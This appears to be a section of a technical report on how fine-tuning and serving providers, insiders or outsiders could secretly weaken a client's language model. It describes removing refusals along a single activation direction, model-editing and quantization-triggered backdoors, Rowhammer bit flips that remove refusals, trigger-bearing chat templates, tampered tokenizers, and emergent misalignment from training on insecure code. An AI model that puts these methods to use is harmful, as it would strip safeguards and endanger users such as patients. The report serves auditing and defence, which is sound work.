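Mixing 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 did no better.

The damage can happen quickly. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs in batches of 20, a total of 25 updates. This raised the share of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. In a Qwen model of similar size, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

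Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, while Qwen's fell by less than five points. Guo and colleagues regard this loss of general ability as comparatively mild, but a client who ran the test before and after would notice the drop in Llama's score.

The ability to refuse seems to survive inside the damaged model. In a version of Llama with extra safety training, Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activations from before the fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying at the start of an answer. Training on ten safety examples afterwards reduced harmful answers to zero. A client that discovers the problem can therefore repair it with little data, though it may have to ask the same provider to run the repair.

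The client's own data can also weaken a model's safety. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples did not make the model measurably more harmful (its harmfulness score was 1.01 before and 1.00 after). The researchers then reworded the questions in four ways that made the original model progressively more inclined to refuse them, while keeping the harmless answers, the dataset size and the amount of training the same. The resulting models' scores differed by up to 0.96 points. If a client's assistant stops refusing harmful requests, that alone does not show that somebody changed the training settings.

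### Learning rate and batch size

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor settings cause much of the damage. They fine-tuned models on Dolly, first with ordinary settings and then with the best combination they found of learning rate, batch size, epochs and *gradient accumulation*, which adds up gradients from several small batches before each update. The table compares the two fine-tuned versions of each model:

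| Model | Harmful answers, ordinary settings | Harmful answers, tuned settings | Score on harmless prompts, ordinary | Score on harmless prompts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 80.5% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 82.9% | 77.6% |

The tuned models gave far fewer harmful answers but did worse on harmless prompts, so part of the improvement may come from a general reluctance to answer. Tuning helped less against *jailbreaks*, requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Llama's rate of harmful answers to these fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%.

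Kim and colleagues propose that refusals survive only in a narrow region around the original weights, while general ability survives in a wider one. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared well before general ability did. With a high learning rate, training takes larger steps and can leave the narrow region sooner. A small batch makes the steps more erratic, because each step is based on an average over the batch, and the random error in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Cutting the batch from 128 examples to 16 multiplies the error by √8, or about 2.8.

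Qi and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Llama-2, where harmful answers generally increased when they raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and reduced the batch size from 128 to between 16 and 64. However, harm may not keep rising as batches get smaller. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) used harmless examples chosen for how much they damage a model's safety, and found that harmfulness peaked at batch sizes of 10 to 20. Harmfulness also rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 0.00005.

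A low learning rate does not guarantee safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports an attempt to make models resist jailbreaks by training them on another model's responses. The training made them less safe, and no learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0002 produced a net improvement.

A changed learning rate can also defeat methods meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning. *AsFT* (2025) tested two earlier methods of this kind and found that both worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates. Outside that range, harmful answers increased rapidly. A client could pay for one of these methods and receive it, but still lose the benefit because the provider used a different base learning rate.

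### Cutting a run short

Under-training saves the provider the most money, but there is little sign that it weakens refusals. Most of the damage to refusals in Guo and colleagues' Llama model came within the first 25 updates. After 1,250 updates, using 5,000 training examples instead of 100, 71.2% of the model's answers were harmful, slightly less than after 25 updates. Its MMLU score fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

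Qi and colleagues also found that training for more epochs did not necessarily produce more harmful answers, probably because an overfitted model gets worse at answering harmful requests too. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared one epoch with three in models of up to 4 billion weights. Compliance with harmful requests usually changed little in English but fell in some other languages, which the researchers also attribute to a loss of ability.

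With some training data, a provider that secretly stops a run early can deliver a safer model than the full run would. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code to study emergent misalignment. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it consistently. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 updates but was still no less aligned than a model trained on secure code. It became misaligned later in the run.

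This seems to conflict with the finding by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues that no learning schedule they tried kept a model better aligned while it learned its narrow task equally well. The choice of task may explain the difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, misalignment appeared early in all 12 models, and no stopping point avoided it while preserving 90% of what the model had learned.

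OpenAI's service gave Schreiber and Goldstein no suitable checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. This shrank the alignment gap between the models trained on insecure and secure code from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a ten-point scale, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. If a client chose the low rate but the provider's software ignored the setting, the client would get a model with about four times the misalignment. That model would still look slightly better in the client's own test, because its task score would be about 2% higher.

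### The starting checkpoint and the form of training

Guo and colleagues also gave Llama extra safety training before the harmless fine-tuning, using either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned each version in two ways, by training all the weights or by using LoRA. These are the shares of harmful answers:

| Starting checkpoint | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
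|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

The two versions with extra safety training gave no harmful answers at first, but after training on 100 harmless examples, their rates of harmful answers differed by 26 percentage points. A client that tested only whether the starting model refused harmful requests could not have told the two versions apart. The client would need a way to confirm the exact weights, so Jin and colleagues require the provider to publish a fingerprint of the base model before training.

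LoRA needs less memory than training all the weights, so a provider might use it without saying so. In these experiments, LoRA preserved more of the refusals. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so the difference may not be due to LoRA alone. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the method that needs less memory is always more dangerous.

### The order of the examples

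Changing only the order of the training examples can change the result, because each gradient depends on where the previous update left the weights. For instance, suppose a model has a single weight, w, that starts at 0. One example has the gradient w − 1, which pulls the weight towards 1. Another has the gradient 3(w + 1), which pulls it harder towards −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, using the first example and then the second moves the weight to 0.1 and then to −0.23. The reverse order moves it to −0.3 and then to −0.17. With a learning rate of 0.01, the final weights are −0.0203 and −0.0197, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate shrinks the difference a hundredfold, from 0.06 to 0.0006.

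Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed how much harm this can do. They trained small classifiers and sorted the data by how badly a model was currently predicting it, using four different patterns. The ranges show accuracy on new data across the four patterns:

| Task | Random order | Whole batches reordered | Individual examples reordered |
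|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of image) | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of image) | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News (news topics) | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the training data stayed above 96% even when individual examples were out of order, so a client that watched only the training figures would have thought the run had succeeded. Testing the model on new data would have exposed the failure immediately.

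A backdoor is harder to notice. Shumailov and colleagues inserted one by choosing genuine, correctly labelled images whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned images. The trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the model, as a provider would, and 68% of the time without that access. Training on poisoned images instead gave a success rate of 99%.

It is unclear how far these results apply to fine-tuning a language model. Shumailov and colleagues trained their classifiers for 50 to 200 epochs and found that the attacks needed a sufficiently high learning rate, whereas fine-tuning typically makes a few passes over the data at a low rate. The closest later evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who varied where poisoned examples appeared in Llama's fine-tuning data. The backdoor worked best when they spread the examples evenly through the run and less well when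 they grouped them at the beginning or end. Order evidently matters in language models too, but this experiment relied on altered data, and ordinary random shuffling already worked well for the attacker.

### A second goal in the loss

The loss function determines what the model learns from its examples. If someone adds a hidden goal to it, the software minimises

L_total = L_task + λ × L_hidden

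where λ sets the weight of the hidden goal. The gradient then becomes g_task + λ × g_hidden, and every update serves both goals.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, inserted backdoors into image classifiers by changing the code that computes the loss, without touching the stored data. Their code created poisoned inputs in memory during training and balanced the backdoor task against the main task to keep ordinary accuracy high. One backdoor responded to a single pixel, and another switched the model to a covert task that violated people's privacy. The attacker had to change the code before training but needed no access to the data, the running program or the finished model. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) adds that loss code is hard to audit and test. An honest provider could therefore unknowingly install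 compromised code as part of a software library.

In a more recent experiment, *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) changed the gradient directly, which has the same effect as adding a term to the loss. They chose 100 cases that a model got right but in which its second choice was almost as likely, then added a gradient favouring the second choice during 100 updates. This changed the answer in 86% of the cases for Qwen3-4B, a language model, and in all of them for an image classifier and a text classifier.

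In longer runs of 10,000 updates, the altered settings changed all ten chosen answers in both Qwen and the image classifier. The image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%, and Qwen's accuracy at predicting tokens rose by 0.024 percentage points. No ordinary test would detect such small differences. But changing an answer that is nearly tied with another is much easier than teaching an assistant a consistent bias.

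### Four shortcuts

Su and colleagues built OVIG to check outsourced training by replaying parts of a run and comparing gradients. To test it, they simulated four simpler deviations.

Training software often divides a batch into *microbatches* that fit in memory. The simulated provider skips one in ten, which saves about 10% of the computation. If it skips them at random, the error in the average gradient grows by only about 5%. Each example then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of never being used over three epochs, so training would miss about 10 of the insurer's 10,000 examples. If the provider chooses which examples to skip, it could leave out all 100 of the insurer's safety examples for the same saving.

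In a **stale update**, the provider reuses a gradient from an earlier step instead of computing a new one. This saves nearly all of that step's computation, but the model trains twice on the old batch and skips the current one.

A provider can lower the precision of training by calculating with 16-bit numbers and storing the results as 32-bit ones, so that the finished file has the promised format. Rounding matters most when updates are small. For example, the common 16-bit format has no number between 1 and about 1.001, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Much training software avoids this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, so the harm from lower precision depends on such details.

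With a **disturbed data path**, the stored data stays intact, but the software changes it on the way to the model. The simulation altered one token in each text or 10% of the positions in an image. Such changes save no computation, so they are more likely to come from a fault or a saboteur than from a provider cutting costs.

OVIG detected all four, but these tests measured how far the gradients deviated, not how much worse the finished model became. Dropping microbatches at random might make no difference a user could notice.

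### Where saving money costs safety

Skipping work and using coarser arithmetic save money directly, and most likely make the model somewhat less accurate. The learning rate is more worrying because the gentle settings in Kim and colleagues' experiments learned more slowly, so they added epochs to compensate. A provider that wants to reach in one epoch the loss the client expects after three has a reason to raise the learning rate, which may unintentionally weaken refusals. A malicious employee could also raise it on purpose without changing the file, the number of steps or the bill.

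It is fairly easy to detect that a model refuses fewer harmful requests. Testing it on a hundred such requests would usually distinguish a model that answers 5% of them from one that answers 16%. But the client doesn't know what rate the agreed settings would have produced. It can run the same training job elsewhere and compare the results if the base model is open, but has to rely on what the provider says if the model is proprietary.

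The evidence from commercial services is thin. Qi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo when OpenAI let clients set only the number of epochs, and Schreiber and Goldstein used GPT-4o. The researchers were customers who chose the settings themselves, so their results show what a setting can do, not whether a provider has ever secretly changed one. GPT-4o's misalignment fell sharply at the lower learning rate, which suggests that OpenAI applied the requested setting. To audit providers properly, an auditor would submit the same job on the same open model to several of them, download the weights where possible, and compare them with a run on the auditor's own machines. We lack such results for fine-tuning, although the audits of Llama endpoints did much the same for serving in 2024.

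## Experiments on altered weights and serving software

A provider can train a model exactly as agreed and change it afterwards. The change may be in the stored weights, in the copy of the weights that a graphics processor (GPU) holds in memory, or in the software that prepares the model's input and turns its output into text. Even an accurate training record would not show any of these changes.

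### Removing refusals from the weights

The copy at Prime Intellect that had its refusals removed kept its skill at science questions because refusing depends on only a small part of a model's computation. A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*, which each layer uses and adds to. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number.

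Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, which gave a single direction in the model's activation space. When they removed every activation's component along this direction, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless instructions. Editing the weights so that no layer's output has a component along the direction makes the removal permanent.

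A two-dimensional example shows why so little else changes. If an activation is (3, 4) and the refusal direction is the first axis, the edit turns the activation into (0, 4) and leaves the second number unchanged. In a real model, the edit removes one dimension out of thousands, and most of the model's knowledge lies in the others.

*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of removing the direction from ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The share of harmful answers rose from 9% to 80% on average, while accuracy on a set of general tests fell by 0.16 percentage points. The edit changes 4.6 billion weights on average, most of them only slightly. It needs no further training and no client data, so anyone who can overwrite the stored file of a client's fine-tuned model could apply it.

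Later researchers have questioned whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal. Some found that refusal occupies several dimensions, and that removing several directions works better than removing one. According to the review in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), others found that different refusal directions had nearly identical effects, in which case the extra dimensions may not matter much in practice. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model whose refusals have been removed may therefore still represent a request as harmful internally.

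Young also tested the claim that newer models resist the edit. The study compared an older and a newer release in five pairs of open models, using 972 harmful requests. After direction-based removal, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older one's. With a newer method that adjusts whole weight matrices, the range was 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Resistance therefore seems to vary by model, and newer releases are not reliably more resistant, but each result for the second method comes from a single run per model.

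Developers can train some protection into a model. Young describes one defence that cut the success rate of removal on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%, and another that planted decoy directions and cut an automated tool's success rate from 88.7% to 18%. Defences designed against harmful fine-tuning did much worse. An attacker who tried 96 variants of the edit and kept the best still succeeded 79–98% of the time, compared with 99% when there was no defence.

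The loss of ability is also small only on average. Removal tools try to limit side effects by checking how far the edit shifts the model's first token, but Young found that this check did not reliably limit the loss of ability. Another study in the same review found that edited models made more optimistic decisions on a task where the original models had never refused anything. Such a model could give the insurer's customers a more optimistic view of their claims even if they never asked it for anything harmful.

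### Backdoors in a few layers

Somebody with access to the weights can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data, by adapting *model editing*, a technique researchers developed to correct single facts. Some layers behave roughly like a lookup table in which the internal representation of "CEO of Apple" retrieves that of "Tim Cook". An edit can make a trigger retrieve an answer the attacker chooses while barely changing the other entries.

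*BadEdit* (2024) describes such an edit to two older models, GPT-2-XL and GPT-J. It used 15 examples and took two minutes for the smaller model, where conventional poisoning used 67,349 examples and more than two hours. It changed about 2% of that model's weights. These are the results on classifying film reviews, with a few solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success with trigger | Success after retraining on clean reviews |
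|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights) | 86.12% | 86.08% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 92.66% | 92.55% | 100% | 89% |

Unlike many backdoors learned from data, this one survived retraining on the full clean dataset. But both models are far weaker than anything a client would rent today, and choosing between "positive" and "negative" is much simpler than steering a conversation.

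*Concept-ROT* (2024) triggers a backdoor with a concept instead of a specific word. If the concept were flooding, any customer who asked about a flooded cellar would activate the backdoor, and an attacker would not need to add a code word to the question.

Jin and colleagues applied both methods to a more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B, changing four of its layers (7 to 10) and using computer science as the concept for Concept-ROT. They then recomputed the altered layers and compared the outputs with those of the clean model. Both edits produced large deviations, and meaningful tampering in general exceeded normal rounding differences by several orders of magnitude. An edit can therefore be obvious to anyone who can recompute the altered layers. The experiment did not measure how often the backdoors worked, so it provides little evidence about the danger to users of a model like Llama.

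### Behaviour that appears after quantization

Quantization can switch on behaviour that someone has hidden in the full-precision weights, because it rounds different weights to the same value. If the quantized format keeps only multiples of 0.1, a weight can move anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35 and still round to 0.3. Two full-precision models that behave differently can therefore become the same model after quantization.

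*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrates an attack that takes effect only when a model is quantized, meaning its weights are rounded to lower precision. The attacker starts with a malicious model and trains the bad behaviour away, while keeping the weights within ranges that still round to the malicious version. The published file passes safety tests at full precision, but once a user quantizes it, the model may, for instance, mention a brand such as McDonald's in its answers. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) develops the attack further and covers three common formats, one with 8 bits per weight and two with 4.

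The attacker only needs to publish a model in a public library and does not need access to the provider. An honest provider that downloads the model, tests it and then quantizes it to save money unknowingly activates the hidden behaviour. A fingerprint check would not detect the attack, because the downloaded file is exactly the one its publisher released. Fine-tuning before quantization might disrupt the attack by pushing weights across the rounding boundaries, but both papers consider users who quantize the file without modifying it first.

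Clients who test the endpoint are testing the quantized model, so they could notice a brand name that keeps turning up, but they probably wouldn't notice a behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Developers' published scores don't help clients detect either one if the scores come from the full-precision version.

### Flipped bits in memory

An attacker who cannot reach the stored weights may still be able to damage the copy loaded in memory. One way is to exploit *Rowhammer*, a weakness of memory chips. A program that repeatedly activates one row of memory cells makes charge leak from neighbouring rows, until a 0 there turns into a 1 or the reverse. The program doesn't need permission to write to the row it damages.

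The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. A 16-bit weight consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its digits. Coalson and colleagues give the example of −0.1094, which is −1.75 × 2⁻⁴. A flip in the mantissa can change it to −1.875 × 2⁻⁴, or about −0.117. A flip in the exponent can change it to −1.75 × 2¹², which is −7,168.

*GPUHammer* (2025) showed that Rowhammer attacks work on NVIDIA GPUs. On an RTX A6000, a workstation card, searching four memory banks for 30 hours each found only eight bits that would flip. Across five image classifiers, flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight cut average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%, based on the worst of 50 attempts for each model. Eight attempts were usually enough. Flips in the mantissa made almost no difference.

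Language models are fragile in the same way. *SBFA* (2025) reports accuracy near zero after one flipped bit. Users would complain about such a collapse within minutes, so other researchers have looked for damage that is harder to notice. *SilentStriker* (2025) uses about 50 flips to make a model much less accurate while its text stays fluent. *BitHydra* (2025) uses one to four flips to make the answers to over 90% of prompts reach the maximum length, which would be expensive for a client that pays by the token.

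The flips most relevant to users are those that remove refusals. Coalson and colleagues searched for such bits in the ten models on which they had also tried removing the refusal direction:

| Model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, direction removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Bits flipped | Harmful answers, bits flipped | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
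| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 85% | −0.34 | 25 | 87% | −1.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 93% | −0.22 | 20 | 87% | +0.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8% | 94% | −0.23 | 18 | 98% | −2.56 |
| Qwen2 7B | 14% | 82% | +0.15 | 25 | 93% | −1.01 |
| Average of all ten | 9% | 80% | −0.16 | 18 | 90% | −2.26 |

These figures assume that the attacker can flip any bit. On a real A6000, with only a few usable bits, the team still got five models to give harmful answers to 69–91% of requests. An average loss of 2.26 points is smaller than the insurer's three-point drop, so a client would need an even larger test to notice it.

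The attacker can also choose which bits to flip by studying a closely related model. Flipping bits that the team found in one version of the open Tulu 3 model made 70% of answers harmful in another version with different final training. Transfer was much weaker between less closely related models. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found that flipping bits chosen in a language model also cut the accuracy of image-reading models built on it by at least half. Keeping a fine-tune of a public model private may therefore give a client less protection than expected against an attacker who has studied the original.

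None of these attacks requires physical access to the machine. GPUHammer and PrisonBreak both assume that the attacker and victim take turns on the same GPU, as some cloud platforms allow, and that the attacker can influence where the victim's data is placed in memory. They also assume that *error correction*, which stores extra check bits and repairs single bit flips, is off. It is often turned off because it takes up memory and slows the GPU down. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes that tenants can sometimes turn it off themselves.

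*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to defeat error correction, which had been NVIDIA's main recommended defence. The method produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with error correction off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At such rates, two or three flips sometimes land in the same small group of bits, which is more than the check bits can repair. With error correction on, an A6000 suffered an unrepairable error about once an hour, and each one made the card unusable until it was reset. The team also used such errors to gain administrator rights on the whole system. This may be the more serious result for clients, because an intruder with those rights has little need to flip individual bits.

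Judging the threat by flip counts alone would still make it seem broader than it is. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, a data-centre chip with a different kind of memory, but it tested only four banks of one such chip, which is weak evidence of safety. The attack also depends on sharing a GPU with the victim, which a provider can prevent by giving each customer whole GPUs. The provider's own staff can change the weights directly, so Rowhammer is mainly useful to outsiders.

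Memory faults also go undetected by fingerprint checks of the weight file. The file on disk is unchanged, so its fingerprint still matches even though the model in memory gives different answers. Reloading the weights removes both the fault and most of the evidence of it.

### One flipped bit in a shared prompt

A bit flip can affect users without changing the weights. When many requests begin with the same system prompt, serving software computes the model's internal results for that prompt once, keeps them in memory and reuses them for each of those requests. A flip in one stored value can therefore affect every user of the product.

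Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, simulated such faults in software, with the small model Qwen3-8B. They flipped one bit at each of 30 random places in the stored results and checked questions that the model had answered correctly before. These are the results for flips in the top mantissa bit:

| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong |
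|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% |

Most changes were harmless rewordings, except in trivia, where a different answer is usually wrong. Nearly all the damage was on questions that the undamaged model sometimes got wrong when asked repeatedly, so the errors looked like its usual ones. Grouping requests differently, with no fault present, made 1.5% of the correct reasoning answers wrong, so a healthy server might produce part of the 3.8%.

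The system prompt forbade medical advice. After 11 of the 30 flips, the model refused at least one medical question as instructed but then made a medical claim, such as blaming a stiff neck on a pillow. The claims were mild and appeared on only two of the test questions. Yamamoto and Matsuura conclude that providers should check the stored data, because monitoring the answers will not reveal the fault.

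### Unchanged weights, different answers

Everything else around the model can change its answers too. In simplified form, the text that reaches the user is

answer = R(D(S(M(T(p, x); θ))))

where x is the user's question, p is the system prompt, T is the chat template, M is the model with weights θ, S is the sampling software, D is the part of the tokenizer that turns token numbers back into text, and R is any later step that stores or rewrites answers. A fingerprint of the weights is a function of θ alone. It comes out the same whatever happens to p, T, S, D or R.

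The system prompt is the easiest part of an AI service to change, as the unauthorised edits to Grok's instructions showed. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which altered system prompts alone persistently influenced a model. However, an altered system prompt is present in every conversation, so there are many chances to detect it.

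Many chat templates are small programs that can test conditions, so an altered template can add a hidden instruction to the model's input only in certain cases. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to templates so that they inserted such an instruction only when the user's message contained a certain phrase. When the phrase appeared, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% across 18 models from seven families. In another version, the models included a web address of the attacker's choice more than 80% of the time.

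Without the phrase, the altered template produces exactly the same input as the original, so no number of test questions that lack the phrase could reveal the change, though reading the template would reveal it at once. A backdoor in the weights, by contrast, may slightly change ordinary answers. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that places its instruction after the client's own system prompt, where the model treats it as part of the client's instructions.

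The attack also worked on AI agents that use software tools. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 trials on two agent tests, and the template got past every defence against hidden instructions in those tests. It adds its text after the defences have inspected what users and documents put into the conversation. Better models offer little protection, because the attack depends on the model following instructions well.

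An outsider can spread such a template by publishing it with a model. In GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. Changing the template therefore changes the fingerprint of the whole file but not a fingerprint of the weights alone. Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered files. A provider or an employee with access to the serving software can install the template without publishing it.

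The tokenizer also converts the token numbers a model outputs into text, using a vocabulary file that lists the text for each number. Holmes (2026), in *Tampered Tokenizers*, describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which changing one entry in that file altered the output. The model chose the same numbers as before, but the number for the changed entry now stood for different text. One change sent every link through an attacker's server, another turned a request to list files into a command that deleted one, and a third added an extra action whenever an agent used a tool. If the insurer's assistant linked to a claims form, the first change could pass customers' details to the attacker while the form still worked.

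Such a change survives fine-tuning because training adjusts the weights, not the vocabulary file. In May 2026, HiddenLayer found no public scanner that would detect it. A careful reader would have a better chance of noticing it, since the altered link is visible in the full address. Multiple-choice tests would not reveal the change because they would not contain a link.

Sampling settings can make answers less accurate without any hidden text. Suppose that at one point in an answer the model gives the right token a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales them to total 100%, which gives 75% and 25%. If an answer depends on three such choices, the chance of getting all of them right falls from 73% to 42%. Unlike most of the changes above, this would show up in an ordinary accuracy test, but the client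 could easily attribute it to a poor model. The bug at Anthropic that sometimes dropped the most probable token was similar.

Whoever controls the last step, R, chooses the words the user receives, so no experiment is needed to show that R can change an answer. A stored reply might tell one customer about the excess on another customer's policy, and a rewritten reply might change a single phone number. Both providers and routers can make such edits. Nobody has measured how often users or clients would notice, but that probably depends more on how sparingly the editor changes replies than on the model.

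### Access needed and visibility in tests

In this table, those with "control of the serving software" include the provider's staff and any intruder with the same access rights. The sampling figure comes from the calculation above, and the other figures come from experiments.

| Component altered | Access needed | Effect measured | Would ordinary capability tests show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, refusal direction | Permission to overwrite the weights | Harmful answers up from 9% to 80%; accuracy down 0.16 points | Rarely; a test of refusals would |
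| Weights, a few layers | Permission to overwrite the weights | Up to 100% success with the trigger; accuracy almost unchanged | No |
| Weights, before quantization | Ability to publish a model that the provider adopts | Harmless at full precision, malicious once quantized | Not at full precision; otherwise only if the test covers the behaviour |
| Weights in memory, one bit | A program on the same GPU | Image classifiers' accuracy down from 71% to 0.08% | Yes, at once |
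| Weights in memory, 5–25 bits | A program on the same GPU, and knowledge of the model or a close relative | Harmful answers up from 9% to 90%; accuracy down 2.26 points | Only with many questions |
| Stored results for a shared prompt, one bit | A program on the same GPU (simulated) | 0.3–3.8% of correct answers became wrong | Hard to tell from ordinary errors |
| System prompt | Control of the serving software | Persistent influence on answers | Only if the instruction affects the tested subjects |
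| Chat template | Control of the serving software, or ability to publish a model | Accuracy down from 90% to 15% with the trigger | No, unless a question contains the trigger |
| Tokenizer | Control of the serving software, or ability to publish a model | Redirected links, changed commands, added actions; no rates | Only if the test output contains the altered text |
| Sampling | Control of the serving software | Three-choice answer right 42% of the time instead of 73% (calculated) | Yes, but not the cause |
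| Stored or rewritten answers | Control of the serving software, or a place between client and provider | No rates | Not if the edits are selective |

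## Studies of harm to the client's users

An altered model harms people only when a person or program acts on its answers. Most experiments on poisoned data, edited weights and changed templates measure only the answers. Apparently no published study has examined people who used a product while its provider was secretly running a changed model, so the evidence on harm comes from two separate kinds of study. Some researchers alter a model as a provider could and count its bad answers, while others build a biased assistant and measure what people do after talking to it.

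### Wrong answers in medicine and law

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, altered a commercial model through Microsoft's fine-tuning service. They took 1,200 hospital discharge notes and generated a sound and a harmful answer to three questions about each patient: whether to recommend the Covid-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sound answers for 1,000 patients or on the harmful ones, then tested each version on the other 200. They also tried an ordinary GPT-4o with a harmful instruction in its prompt. These are the shares of patients for whom each version made a recommendation:

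| Recommendation | Ordinary GPT-4o | Harmful instruction in prompt | Trained on sound answers | Trained on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous pair of drugs | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| X-ray | 60.2% | 89.6% | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The drugs were ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin, which together can cause serious bleeding. The altered models also justified their advice, for example by explaining how the vaccine might worsen a patient's existing illness, so a reader without medical training would have had little reason to doubt it. On three standard medical tests, the models trained on harmful answers scored within four points of their sound counterparts in eight of nine comparisons and 6.5 points lower in the ninth.

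No patient received this advice. The harmful behaviour had no trigger, so a client that asked its assistant about a few vaccinations would have noticed it at once. The attack also needed many harmful examples. Recommendations of X-rays and CT scans kept rising until about 75% of the training examples were harmful, whereas Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with a few hundred or fewer. Without a trigger, sound and harmful examples give opposite answers to the same kind of question, which probably explains the difference. An employee at the provider could replace most of the file, but an outside supplier could not.

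Changing the prompt was about as effective as retraining the model and requires far less access. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that inserted instructions produced unsafe advice from commercial models in 102 of 108 simulated conversations. They also worked in 33 of the 36 most dangerous scenarios, some involving drugs that must not be taken in pregnancy. The researchers played both patient and attacker, so the study shows what a router or an employee could make a model recommend, but not whether real patients would follow the advice.

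Much smaller shares of false text can matter if they enter the base model's training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues (2025) put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. The 0.001% share can't be applied to the insurer's fine-tuning, because 0.001% of its 10,000 examples is a tenth of one example. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares answers with a database of biomedical facts, which caught 91.9% of the harmful responses; 81.3% of its warnings were correct. A client can run a filter like this on its own machines without the provider's help.

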